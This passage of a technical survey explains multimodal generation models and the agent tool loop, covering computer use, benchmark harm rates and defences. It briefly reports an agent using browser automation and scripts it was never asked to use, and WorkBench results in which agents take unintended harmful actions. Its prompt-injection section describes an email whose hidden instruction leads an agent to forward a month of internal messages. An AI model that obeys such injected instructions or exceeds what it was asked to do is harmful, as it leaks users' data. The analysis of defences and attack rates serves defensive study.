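At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the picture. To generate, software starts from fresh noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction:

$$z_{t+\Delta t}=z_t+\Delta t\cdot v_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

This example follows a single pixel through four such steps. Suppose the caption fits only two pictures, equally common in the training data, and the pixel is white (+1) in one and black (−1) in the other. A perfectly trained network averages these two values, weighting each by how well it fits the pixel's current value. The predicted velocity is that average minus the current value, divided by the time left.

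| Time t | Pixel value | Weighted average | Velocity | Next value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | −0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.165 | −0.28 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.544 | 0.48 | 0.425 |
| 0.75 | 0.425 | 1.000 | 2.30 | 1.000 |

The pixel first drifts towards grey, because both pictures are still possible, and then moves to white. If it had started at −0.5, it would have ended up black. A real network updates all the pixels together, so when one pixel turns white, the others take values that fit with it. The broad layout settles in the early steps and the texture in the late ones.

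Most systems run these steps on a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then converts to pixels. There are about four to fifty steps, and each covers the whole image. Software often computes the velocity twice, with and without the caption, and exaggerates the difference so that the result fits the caption more closely. For editing, the network can take the original picture as an extra input, or start from a partly noised copy to preserve the layout.

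### Transfusion

In August 2024 researchers at Meta and elsewhere published Transfusion, which trained one transformer on both kinds of loss:

$$L=L_{\text{AR}}+\lambda L_{\text{diff}}$$

Transfusion trains one network to predict text one token at a time and to generate images by diffusion. Its training objective adds the losses for the two tasks, with the image loss multiplied by 5. Each text token can use only the tokens before it, while the patches of an image can all use one another. The patches keep continuous values, so they avoid the detail lost when Chameleon rounds image data to the nearest entries in a fixed codebook. Transfusion generated better images than Chameleon's approach with less than a third of the computation.

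Later open models, such as BAGEL in 2025, kept the idea but replaced the diffusion loss with flow matching. Because training is still split between two losses, a mixed model normally can't revise a sentence to suit the illustration once it has moved on to the image. Kim and colleagues built their model partly to remove that restriction.

### Masked diffusion

Dynin-Omni, an open model with 8 billion weights that Seoul National University released in April 2026, applies one method to text, pictures and speech. It turns all of them into tokens from a shared vocabulary. It can read video as well, but not produce it. Instead of adding noise, training hides a random share t of the tokens, and the network fills them in:

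$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in M_t}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}})\right]$$

M_t is the set of hidden positions. The factor 1/t stops heavily masked examples from dominating. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, hiding 20% gives about 200 terms with a weight of 5, and hiding 80% gives about 800 terms with a weight of 1.25, so the weights add up to about 1,000 in both cases.

The task depends on what is hidden. The model answers a question about a picture when the answer is hidden, and generates an image from a caption when the picture is hidden. At the start of a run, every output position is hidden. The network predicts all of them, software keeps the predictions with the highest probability and hides the rest again, and the cycle repeats. Dynin-Omni does this for a whole image at once but works through text and speech in blocks, since their order matters more.

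One run can also produce a story's text, illustration and narration together, with each part shaped by the others while they are still unfinished. On a storytelling test, Dynin-Omni beat systems that call separate image and speech generators. Kim and colleagues also tried generating the parts in two stages. Joint generation was faster because it took fewer sampling steps, but it only approached the quality of the best two-stage version.

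Masked models also need special training to learn when to stop. The model fills in a sequence of a given length and marks the unused positions with an end token. When Kim and colleagues trained their model to predict that token while it was still learning speech and video, it cut its outputs short. When they left the token out of training for too long, the model repeated itself. They solved both problems by leaving the token out of the first training stage and restoring it in the second.

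The model is weaker at mathematics than Qwen3-8B, a good text model of the same size. It scored 83.7% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 47.4% on the harder MATH test, while Qwen3-8B scored 89.8% and 60.8%. The two had different training data, so masking may not be the reason for the gap.

### Lettering, detail, speed and editing

| Method | Lettering in pictures | Fine detail | Speed | Editing |
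|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | Can use the language model's knowledge of spelling | Codebook limits it | One pass per token | Rewrites the picture in order, with no way back |
| Diffusion or flow matching | Depends heavily on training | Continuous values preserve it | A few to dozens of passes over the whole picture | Can start from the original picture |
| Transfusion-style mix | Can use the language model's knowledge of spelling | As in diffusion | Text token by token, pictures as in diffusion | As in diffusion, but earlier text stays fixed |
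| Masked diffusion | Can use the language model's knowledge of spelling | Codebook limits it | Many tokens per pass | Can hide one region and refill it |

These are tendencies, and training can outweigh them. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Context Unrolling in Omni Models*, compared how well several generators render long text in images. Z-Image and Flux both belong to the diffusion and flow-matching family, but Z-Image scored 93.5 in English and 93.6 in Chinese, while Flux scored 60.7 and 0.5. On an image-editing test, Emu3.5, which learned to predict image tokens, scored 7.59 out of 10, and Qwen-Image-Edit, a diffusion model, scored 7.54. A buyer can therefore infer rather little about how well a product spells or edits from the method it uses.

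### Live speech in Qwen3.5-Omni

A spoken reply has to come promptly as well as sound right. In conversation, people typically leave a gap of around 200 milliseconds between turns. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that comes fairly close to that gap, released in April 2026 by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has one part that reasons, called the Thinker, and another that speaks, called the Talker.

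Suppose a user asks aloud how to get a wine stain out of a shirt. An encoder turns the question into one token for every 160 milliseconds of sound, and the Thinker processes these tokens in chunks while the user is still talking. The Thinker then starts writing a text answer. The Talker receives each piece of text as the Thinker writes it, along with vectors from inside the Thinker that carry information beyond the words. The Talker can use these vectors to adjust pitch, loudness and emotion to suit the conversation, for example by sounding more sympathetic to a user who is upset.

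The Talker outputs several codec tokens per frame of sound, each from a different codebook, because a single token would describe the frame too crudely. This scheme is called residual vector quantisation. The first codebook gives a rough approximation, and each later one encodes the remaining error. For example, to encode 7.3, a first codebook containing 0, 5 and 10 gives 5, which leaves an error of 2.3. A second containing −2, 0 and 2 gives 2, which reduces the error to 0.3. With eight codebooks of 1,024 entries each, a system stores only 8,192 vectors but can represent 1,024⁸ different frames.

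In Qwen3.5-Omni, the Talker's main network predicts the first codebook's token for each frame, and a small additional network predicts the tokens for the other codebooks. A third network converts the frame to a sound wave using only the current and earlier frames, so playback can begin before the whole sentence has been generated. The reported speeds imply 12.5 frames per second, or 80 milliseconds of speech per frame.

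Text and speech advance at different rates, which made earlier versions skip words or misread numbers. The Qwen Team's fix, ARIA, places text and speech tokens in one sequence and limits how far the speech can get ahead. At any point, the ratio of speech tokens to text tokens cannot exceed the ratio for the whole passage. If a passage has 10 text tokens and 40 speech tokens, at most 12 speech tokens can accompany the first three text tokens.

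The delay before the first playable sound depends on the version of the model, the kind of input and the load:

| Simultaneous requests | Flash, sound input | Flash, video input | Plus, sound input | Plus, video input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 235 ms | 426 ms | 435 ms | 651 ms |
| 4 | 298 ms | 891 ms | 619 ms | 1,515 ms |
| 8 | 352 ms | 1,625 ms | 955 ms | 1,980 ms |

The Qwen Team calls these delays "theoretical" and obtained them on its own serving software. A user would also wait for the internet connection and for the system to detect that they had finished speaking. Once speech has started, it should not stall, since the smaller Flash version takes 0.18 seconds to generate a second of sound. The delay is longer with video. With eight requests at once, a reply to someone pointing a camera at the stained shirt would begin after more than a second and a half.

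### Comparison with a speech pipeline

In a speech pipeline, a speech generator reads the language model's written answer aloud. The generator receives only the text, so it has to infer the tone from the words. Qwen3.5-Omni gives its speech generator, the Talker, much more information. But its language model, the Thinker, still writes the answer in words before the Talker speaks, so the output half of the system resembles a pipeline with more information passing between the parts. The Qwen Team calls the whole system a single end-to-end model, although it lists six modules.

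A pipeline can respond quickly, because all three of its parts can work on a stream, but the delays above do not include a pipeline for comparison. A pipeline also lets developers inspect the transcript and replace any part, including the language model. An integrated model has an advantage in turn-taking because it processes the user's audio directly. Qwen3.5-Omni can use the meaning of the audio to judge whether the user is really interrupting, so it can keep speaking when the user murmurs "mm-hm".

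Google sells both a single speech-to-speech model and the parts for a pipeline. According to its October 2026 price list, the single model, Gemini 3.8 Live, costs about half a cent per minute of input and 1.8 cents per minute of output. A pipeline could combine Google's live transcription, at about 0.9 cents a minute, with the speech generator Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS, at 1.35 cents a minute. One minute in each direction costs roughly 2.3 cents either way, but the pipeline still needs a language model. The speech generator's price doubles in January 2027, which will give developers less reason to choose a pipeline based on cost.

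### Gemini Omni from May to November 2026

Gemini Omni Flash, which Google released on 19 May 2026, lets users generate video and edit it through conversation. A user can ask for a clip of a dog on a skateboard, then ask for rain, and the model returns a new version of the clip. Developers got access later. The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images* reports that at first they could make only ten-second clips and could not extend a scene or supply a recording as a reference.

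Google introduced version 1.1 on 27 August, as Nangia and Fortin (2026) announced in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*. It could extend an existing clip in ten-second increments up to 40 seconds, according to DataNorth's *Google releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash with 4K video output*. It could also fill in the motion between a given first and last frame. TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video* explains that the model generated video at 360p or 720p, and that a separate upscaling step produced the higher resolutions, including 4K.

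Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that users can choose any length from 3 to 15 seconds and change a clip turn by turn without starting over. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布*, gives the examples of replacing a product, changing the weather and switching the aspect ratio. But the limit on extended scenes seems to have fallen. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* gives it as 30 seconds.

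| Version | Longest single clip | Longest extended scene | Price per second at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer release | 10 seconds | No extension | $0.10 |
| 1.1 (27 August) | 10 seconds | 40 seconds | $0.10 |
| 1.2 (5 November) | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | $0.07 |

Google bills video by the token, at 5,792 tokens per second of 720p. A 15-second clip therefore uses 86,880 tokens, which cost $1.04 at version 1.2's price of $12 per million. The written request adds a tiny fraction of a cent. With version 1.1, the same length would have cost $1.52, and the user would have had to make a shorter clip and extend it. If Google charges for each edited version as new output, a clip with three rounds of changes costs $4.17. A 15-second draft at 360p costs about 35 cents, and a 4K version costs about $3.14.

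A model that edits by conversation has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone, and these goals conflict. Google DeepMind listed consistency throughout edits among the May version's weaknesses, along with complex motion and accurate lettering. Google promises better consistency in version 1.2. Research models have the same problem. On FiVE, a video-editing test, the model by Yang and colleagues made 72.4% of the requested changes correctly, compared with 48.4% for the next best system. VideoGrain made only 37.2% of the changes but preserved the background better.

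### What Google discloses about Omni's design

Google DeepMind describes Omni as a transformer that natively supports all its input types. Its training data included text, images, video and audio, with captions at different levels of detail for the video and audio. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* says that video and text output come from "a single model".

None of this shows how Omni generates video, since transformers can predict tokens, remove noise or fill in masked positions. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* reported at launch that Google had not disclosed how Omni's architecture related to that of Veo 3, Google's earlier video model, or how much computation a clip required. Google DeepMind says Omni "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models", which could describe one jointly trained network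 or several connected ones. The description also doesn't specify whether the same process generates picture and sound.

The token prices are not a reliable clue to how the model generates video. Google Cloud gave version 1.1 an output limit of 57,920 tokens, exactly enough for ten seconds of video. TrustList lists a limit of 65,536 for version 1.2, which at the same rate would cover only about 11 seconds, yet the model makes 15-second clips. The billed tokens are therefore probably an accounting unit, at least in version 1.2. Even a true count would not settle the question, because diffusion transformers also divide a video into tokens.

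### Sora and the generators now in use

OpenAI previewed its video model Sora in February 2024. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a successor with synchronised dialogue and sound effects, along with an app for making and sharing clips. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026 because it used too much computing power. The product became unavailable on 26 April, which suggests that OpenAI announced the decision in March. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of wider cuts to "side projects" that needed many servers, and reports a plan to bring Sora back.

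Google's prices give some sense of the expense of generating video. A 15-second Omni clip costs as much as 31 pictures of about a million pixels each from Nano Banana 2.1. If an app encourages people to make clips for fun, the expense grows with every user. OpenAI also had other uses for the computers.

In its notice closing Sora, OpenAI directs former users to image creation in ChatGPT, which ChatGPT Images 2.5 now handles. It offers them no other video model, and ChatGPT does not appear to have a music model either. Gemini users have Omni for video, Lyria for music and the Nano Banana models for images. Fifteen-second clips in the Gemini app were at first limited to AI Ultra subscribers, although Google's video editor, Google Vids, offers them free. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* still lists Veo among the company's specialised models, so Omni has not fully replaced it.

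### Whether generating a picture helps a model reason

Keeping generation in separate models may limit how well a model reasons. A person working out which of two chairs is nearer the window may picture the room from above. If models can do something similar, one that both reasons and draws might reason better than one that only reads. Yang and colleagues published a test of this idea in April 2026. Their model, also called Omni but unrelated to Google's, uses 3 billion weights at a time and handles text, images, video and three-dimensional geometry.

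They call the method context unrolling. With the steps numbered from k = 1 to K, it is

$$C_k=C_{k-1}\oplus\phi_k(x,\,C_{k-1}),\qquad y=\psi(x,\,C_K)$$

The model starts with an input, such as two photographs of a room and a question. At each step it performs an operation, for example describing the scene, estimating the camera's position or generating a new view, and keeps the result. It then produces the answer from the input and all the results it has kept.

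For the main test they chose about 200 questions on spatial relations from a benchmark called MMSI:

| What the model produced before answering | Score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.14% | 54 |
| Written reasoning | 28.15% | 56 |
| Estimated camera positions | 30.15% | 60 |
| Generated views from other angles | 34.17% | 68 |

The counts in the last column are based on a total of 199 questions, which matches the percentages. Generated views added 14 correct answers, while written reasoning added only two. The larger gain is encouraging, but even the best result is not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options. On a test of this size, chance alone commonly changes a score by six or seven questions.

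One of the published subscores also makes the effect look larger than it was. The paper gives a score of 19.63% on questions about relative position when the model answered without generating anything first, but the other figures add up only if that score was 29.63%, or 48 out of 162. Generating views first then raised the score on these questions by 6 points, not 16.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the content of the intermediate step matters, not just the extra computation. Yang and colleagues had the model estimate how far away each part of a photograph was. Adding a general description of the scene left accuracy almost unchanged, at 83.27% compared with 83.21% without one. A description of which things were in front of others raised it to 83.88%, and visual tokens, a rough layout in the model's own image code, raised it to 84.01%. The differences are tiny, but a long description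 without spatial information had no real benefit.

One model may not need to do all the work. Omni scored 29.25 when it generated pictures directly from complicated requests, and 43.94 when it first wrote itself a detailed description. Using a description by Gemini 3 Pro, a separate model, raised the score further, to 52.20. Adding visual tokens to Gemini's description raised it to 57.21, but these are harder to get from another model because it would have to use the same code.

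Omni also lost some ability to understand images. It scored 63.8 on the MMStar test, while Qwen3-VL, which is built on the same language model but outputs only text, scored 78.4. Differences in training could explain some of the gap. Researchers could test whether reasoning and drawing need to share weights by giving Qwen3-VL views of the room from a separate image generator and asking it the same spatial questions. Yang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

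## How assistants act through tools

A model that outputs only text can still book a meeting, trim a film or order a picture from an image generator, because the scaffold carries out requests that the model writes. It does so in a loop:

1. The scaffold assembles the input: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and a description of each available tool, with its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts.
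2. The model outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call.
3. If the output is a call, the scaffold checks it against the tool's description and the user's permissions, then runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the input as new tokens.
5. The model runs again on the longer input. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer, the scaffold reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or a person stops it.

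Suppose a user suspects that a colleague, Dmitri, has overdue tasks and asks the assistant to book a meeting with him if so. The model has no view of the project board, so it first outputs a call. In simplified form, with invented details, the call might be:

```json
{"tool": "search_tasks",
 "arguments": {"assigned_to": "dmitri", "completed": false}}
```

The scaffold runs the search and returns:

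```json
{"today": "2023-11-30",
 "results": [{"task": "Fix login page", "due": "2023-11-30"},
             {"task": "Update price list", "due": "2023-11-30"}]}
```

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) describes an error on WorkBench, a test of office tasks. The model was supposed to book a meeting only if tasks were overdue. Both tasks were due that day, so it should have said that neither was overdue and stopped. Instead, it treated them as overdue and booked the meeting. The tools worked correctly, but the model misjudged what they returned.

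Early agents wrote their tool calls in ordinary prose, and the software running them often failed to parse the calls. Model providers now train models on a fixed call format and can enforce it by blocking any next token that would break the format. Blocking guarantees that the call is well formed, but the model can still choose the wrong tool or give it the wrong inputs.

The loop uses a lot of tokens because the scaffold resends the instructions and tool descriptions at every step. In WorkBench these take about 7,000 tokens, so resending them for all 20 permitted steps adds up to about 140,000. Providers can store the repeated part and charge less for it. On long jobs, the record of earlier steps can also reach the model's input limit. Scaffolds usually then replace the record with a summary, which may omit why an earlier fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental alternative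 in its coding product Codex, in which the model keeps notes and can search the full earlier record.

### Search, code, files and connectors

A search tool takes a query and returns extracts from web pages or the user's files. Search matters most for recent events. According to Tenten, a vendor's blog, GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff is 30 April 2026, so without search it could not answer questions about that summer's news.

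A code tool runs a program the model has written, normally in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes can't damage the user's files. It returns whatever the program printed, including any error message. If a program fails because a column is called "Revenue" rather than "Sales", the model can use the error message to fix the mistake. File-editing tools often take a patch, which lists the lines to remove and the lines to replace them with. If the file no longer contains the old lines, the edit fails. This keeps the model from overwriting someone else's change, and it has to read the file again before editing it.

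Connectors link an assistant to other services, such as a calendar or a customer database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. The service's owner, or another developer, runs a small program called an MCP server. The assistant's scaffold gets a list of tools from the server and adds their descriptions to the model's input. When the model calls a tool, the scaffold forwards the call to the server and returns the reply. Linking ten assistants to a hundred services could take a thousand pieces of software without a shared standard, but MCP reduces this to 110, one for each assistant and each service.

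MCP standardises the messages, but it can't ensure that a server works as described or that the model picks the right tool. The model also reads the tool descriptions, so anyone who connects a server is trusting whoever wrote them.

### Computer use

Many programs have no connector, but an assistant can use them through the screen, as a person would. The scaffold takes a screenshot, and the model outputs an action, such as a click at a specific pixel or text to type. The scaffold performs the action and takes another screenshot. The model has to locate small buttons precisely, and models have quickly become better at this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating controls in screenshots of professional software, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% in September 2026, compared with 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

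Working from screenshots is slow for many jobs. A short script can correct 200 cells in a spreadsheet much faster than 200 rounds of clicking and typing. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore let the model choose between running code, using the screen and using accessibility data, which applications supply for screen readers and similar aids. This data lists each control's name, current value and available actions, so the model can select "Save" without finding the button in a screenshot. But some applications expose little of this data, and it may leave out content that a program draws for itself.

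Mixing the three ways creates a new kind of mistake. An action through accessibility data might open a dialog box over the place where the model was about to click. Just before each click, Wang and colleagues' software checks whether the window layout has changed since the last screenshot. If it has, the software blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. They also give the model about a page of written guidance on using the tools, which cut the share of desktop calls rejected for malformed arguments from 17.37% to 1.36%. The tools connect to the scaffold through MCP, so they could attach them to agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

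OSWorld 2.0 is a set of 108 long computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, according to *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In results reported in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra with hybrid tools earned 72.37% of the available credit, 3.55 points more than with a rival interface. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of fully completed tasks, at 35.19%, or about 38 of the 108. The completion rate is closer to what most users care about, since an expense claim with three quarters of its fields filled in still needs someone to finish it.

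Scores are higher on the original OSWorld, whose tasks are much shorter. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers report above-human results on a revised version, OSWorld-Verified. Assistants are also completing long tasks faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, where it scored 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

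### Why code joins the modalities

Programmers have spent decades writing software to read, change and create nearly every kind of file. A program is text, so a language model that can write and run programs can use all of this software. For example, FFmpeg, a free program for handling video and sound, cuts two and a half minutes out of a recording with one line:

`ffmpeg -i meeting.mp4 -ss 00:12:00 -to 00:14:30 clip.mp4`

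Audio filters can reduce a low hum. A PowerPoint file is a compressed folder of mostly text files, and a slide library can write them. In each case, the model only needs to choose the program and write the instructions.

Code also lets assistants work with formats they can't take as input. GPT-6 Astra accepts images but not video, but it can use FFmpeg to save a frame every ten seconds and then read the frames as images. That is often enough to find where a speaker changes slides, but too infrequent to judge a tennis serve.

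An agent with a code tool can build abilities that nobody set up for it. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5 a screenshot of a stray scrollbar and asking it to find the cause. He had not told it to use browser automation, but a few minutes later he saw it open Firefox and go to the faulty dialog box. It then opened Safari and ran a Python script that listed the windows on his screen to find the right one. A short list of tools can therefore understate what an agent can do if one of those tools runs any program the model writes.

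An assistant can use code to edit a file it can't perceive, but it may then be unable to check the result directly. A model without audio input can run a noise filter but can't hear whether the filter has muffled the speaker, so it has to rely on indirect checks, such as measuring the volume or comparing transcripts made before and after.

### From a recorded meeting to a narrated clip

Suppose a sales team records a 40-minute video meeting and asks for a transcript, a chart of sales by region, a slide deck and a two-minute narrated clip. With a main model that takes in text and images and outputs text, the work could go as follows:

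| Step | What does the work | How the assistant has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the sound and reduce a hum | FFmpeg, following the model's commands | Code or tool |
| Transcribe the speech | Speech recogniser | Specialist model |
| Pick out decisions and sales figures | Language model | In the weights |
| Compare the figures with the sales spreadsheet | Connector and a short script | Code or tool |
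| Draw the chart | Plotting library | Code or tool |
| Write the slide text and narration | Language model | In the weights |
| Make a cover picture | Image generator | Specialist model |
| Build the slide file | Slide library | Code or tool |
| Inspect the finished slides | A program converts them to images, which the language model reads | Code or tool, then in the weights |
| Speak the narration | Speech generator | Specialist model |
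| Join slides and narration into a clip | FFmpeg | Code or tool |
| Keep the clip available at a link | The provider's servers | Hosted service |

How much of the work an assistant does through tools depends on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepts audio, so it could transcribe the meeting itself instead of calling a transcription tool, though the user would see one assistant and four files either way.

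A mistake early in the sequence can spread through all the later steps. If the speech recogniser transcribes "fifteen thousand" as "fifty thousand", the plotting library will draw a bar more than three times its correct height, the slide will repeat the number, and the narrator will read it aloud. Every step after the transcript has worked correctly, so inspecting the slides will catch faults such as text running off the edge, but not the wrong number. Comparing the figures with the spreadsheet will reveal that error.

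Assistants appear to be worse at this kind of office work than smooth demonstrations suggest. Zhou and colleagues collected 100 office tasks that take a person 2.32 hours on average. The 220 input files include 77 images and 10 video or sound files, and 40 of the 115 required outputs are slide decks. A program marks the finished files and deducts points for damage that someone would have to repair. In July 2026 the best model scored 17.91 and people scored 27.79, although all the models were faster and cheaper. The models tested were Chinese, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus, so the strongest American models might have done better.

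### How errors compound

If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P=p^{n}$$

If each step of a 50-step task succeeds 99% of the time, an agent completes the whole task about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is about 8%. To complete the task nine times out of ten, the agent would need to get each step right 99.8% of the time. People often use this calculation to argue that agents can't do long tasks.

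The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task and that nobody repairs it. Real agents often notice a failure and try again. Suppose a check catches a share c of the errors, never rejects a correct result, and allows one retry that is as reliable as the first attempt. The chance of getting a step right becomes

$$q=p+(1-p)\,c\,p$$

If an assistant gets each step right 95% of the time, and a check catches 90% of its errors and lets it retry once, its success rate per step rises to 99.3%. Its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8% to about 70%. For an assistant that starts at 99% per step, the same check raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 61% to about 95%. A fairly good check therefore helps as much as a large improvement in the model, such as raising its success rate per step from 95% to 99%.

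Checks also work better during a task than after it. In the notation that Xu and colleagues use for a run of the agent loop, verification is

$$S_t=V(T,E_0,\tau_{0:t},E_t,O_t)$$

The check V compares the task T with the starting workspace E₀, the record of actions τ, the current workspace E_t and the outcome so far, O_t. It can happen at any point t in the run. If the agent finds the "fifty thousand" error just after transcription, it only has to correct one number. If it finds the error after making the clip, it has to redo the chart, a slide and the narration.

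Wang and colleagues build checks into computer use because an application may confirm that it received a command without having carried it out. For example, an agent can tick a box, wait until the application reports that the box is ticked, and only then continue. If the change doesn't appear, the software stops and returns a record of how far it got.

Retries help less when the cause of the error stays the same. A model that interprets "due today" as "overdue" will probably do so again on the second attempt, and may approve its own mistake if it also does the checking. Checks that use outside evidence, such as a spreadsheet or a software test, avoid part of this problem. Some actions can't be undone, so if an email goes to the wrong person, a later check can only detect the mistake.

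### WorkBench Revisited

WorkBench measures both completed tasks and this kind of damage. Its 690 tasks take place in a simulated office with a calendar, an inbox, website statistics, customer records and a project board, which agents use through 26 tools. The scoring program compares the final state of the data in these systems with the correct one, so an agent can take any route and recover from its own mistakes.

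In June 2026 Styles and Miller tested 24 models and compared them with the results from 2024:

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks with unintended harmful actions | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original 2024 result) | 43% | 26% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 15.1% | $0.068 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 3.9% | $0.206 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 |

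Some of the rise from 43% to 98% comes from changes to the test. Styles and Miller corrected faulty answers and unclear instructions, and in their runs GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. The original GPT-4 agent also wrote its tool calls as free text, and badly formatted calls were one of its two largest sources of error. A gain of about 40 points on the corrected test is a better estimate of the improvement than 55, but even that may be too high, because the tasks and answers have been public since 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training.

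Harmful actions became rare because failures became rare. A model that completes 97.7% of tasks can't do harm in more than 2.3% by this measure. Fewer harmful actions are good for users whatever the reason, but the remaining failures are not milder than the old ones. Styles and Miller conclude that capability and safety go together, and that the strongest agents now fail "almost entirely in harmless ways". Their own figures don't support the second claim. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks and took a harmful action in about 13 of them, or roughly four in five. For GPT-4 the share was under half.

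The best models no longer change the wrong calendar event or miss a free slot, and they almost never send information to an invented address. Most of the remaining errors are errors of judgement. When asked whether growth in users exceeded growth in session length, Claude Opus 4.8 compared a percentage with a raw number. Other runs went wrong because the model assumed that the first five search results were the only ones, even though the search tool's description gives a limit of five.

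Styles and Miller regard the scores as optimistic because a real office has years of emails and far messier records. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a harder test based on professional workflows. The Remote Labor Index is stricter still because it requires assistants to complete whole freelance projects.

Developers can also have a model's actions checked before they are carried out. OpenAI tested models on computer tasks chosen to provoke harmful mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 22.0% of cases on its own, and in 4.3% when a second automatic system reviewed its actions first. For GPT-6 Astra, the same review lowered the rate from 2.4% to 1.8%. The review helped Sol, the weaker model, far more, perhaps because the mistakes Astra still makes are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

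### Prompt injection

An attacker can also make an agent take a harmful action through prompt injection, in which the agent treats something in the material it reads as an instruction. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. If a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack works, the agent forwards the messages. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is and can send the same email to thousands of people.

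The weakness comes from the agent loop, in which the user's request and the contents of an email both reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to respect the marks, but this learned behaviour can fail. Ordinary software avoids the problem by keeping commands separate from data.

The recorded meeting is a harder case, with no attacker. Suppose a manager says in it, "Send these figures to the client this afternoon," but the user asked the assistant only for slides. If the assistant emails the client, it has followed an instruction found in its material, even though the manager was sincere and had the authority to give that instruction to a colleague. Yet the user might welcome an offer to draft that email. An assistant that ignored every instruction in a document would be much less useful, so it has to judge which ones its user wants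 it to act on.

Each new input modality is another way for such instructions to reach the assistant. A filter that scans only text will miss those in a photograph, a recording or a film. Conversion adds to the problem, since a speech recogniser turns a spoken instruction into a written one. An agent can receive even a single web page as code, a screenshot or accessibility data, and these may not contain the same words. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) therefore measures whether detectors catch an attack in every view of a page or only in some. An agent with more tools can do more damage once it has been misled.

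Besides training, Anthropic uses two layers of protection, and an attack has to get past both. One inspects the results of tool calls for suspicious instructions before the model acts on them, and the other blocks dangerous actions before the scaffold carries them out. Limiting permissions is cruder but more dependable. An agent that can read email but has no way to send anything out can't forward an email, even if the email contains instructions to do so.

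The security company Gray Swan tested models on 37 scenarios, using 1,804 attacks that had worked against several models in public competitions. Against Claude Fable 5.1, without the safeguards aimed specifically at prompt injection, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 4.1% when the agent worked through the screen, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tool use. The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic, which develops Claude, published these comparisons.

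These attacks were fixed in advance, while a determined attacker can adjust an attempt after seeing it fail. *BrowseSafe++* cites earlier work showing that resistance to fixed attacks doesn't imply resistance to adaptive ones. *RAISED* (2026), which trains models to resist injected instructions, makes no claim about adaptive attacks and calls resistance to them an open question. In November 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reported that even the most robust models still fall to the strongest adaptive attacks. A success rate of only 0.1% would still mean about one success per thousand attempts, and sending a thousand emails costs an attacker almost nothing.

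## How assistants publish and host websites

Most tool calls are over within seconds. A call that publishes a website starts a service that may run for years and deal with people who have never used the assistant. Hosting means keeping a program and its data on servers that answer requests at a web address. An assistant can also write a page's code, show a preview of it or hand over a file without hosting anything:

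| | After the conversation ends | Who can open it | Other people's data | Cost of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Remains as text in the chat | The user | None | Almost none |
| Previewing a page | Stops running | The user | None | Almost none |
| Sharing a file | Copies remain | Anyone who receives a copy | None | Storage |
| Hosting a site | Keeps running | The audience its owner chooses | Can collect and store it | Rises with visitors and stored data |

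Some products are close to the boundary of what counts as hosting. Since October 2026 ChatGPT has been able to put small interactive tools, such as a bill splitter, into its answers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. These tools run inside the conversation and have no public web address. A shared snapshot of a Codex chat has a lasting address, but it is a fixed copy that collects no data. A site that only its owner can open still counts as hosted, because the provider's servers keep it running. The risks grow when the owner lets other people use the site and stores what they type.

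### ChatGPT Sites from June to November 2026

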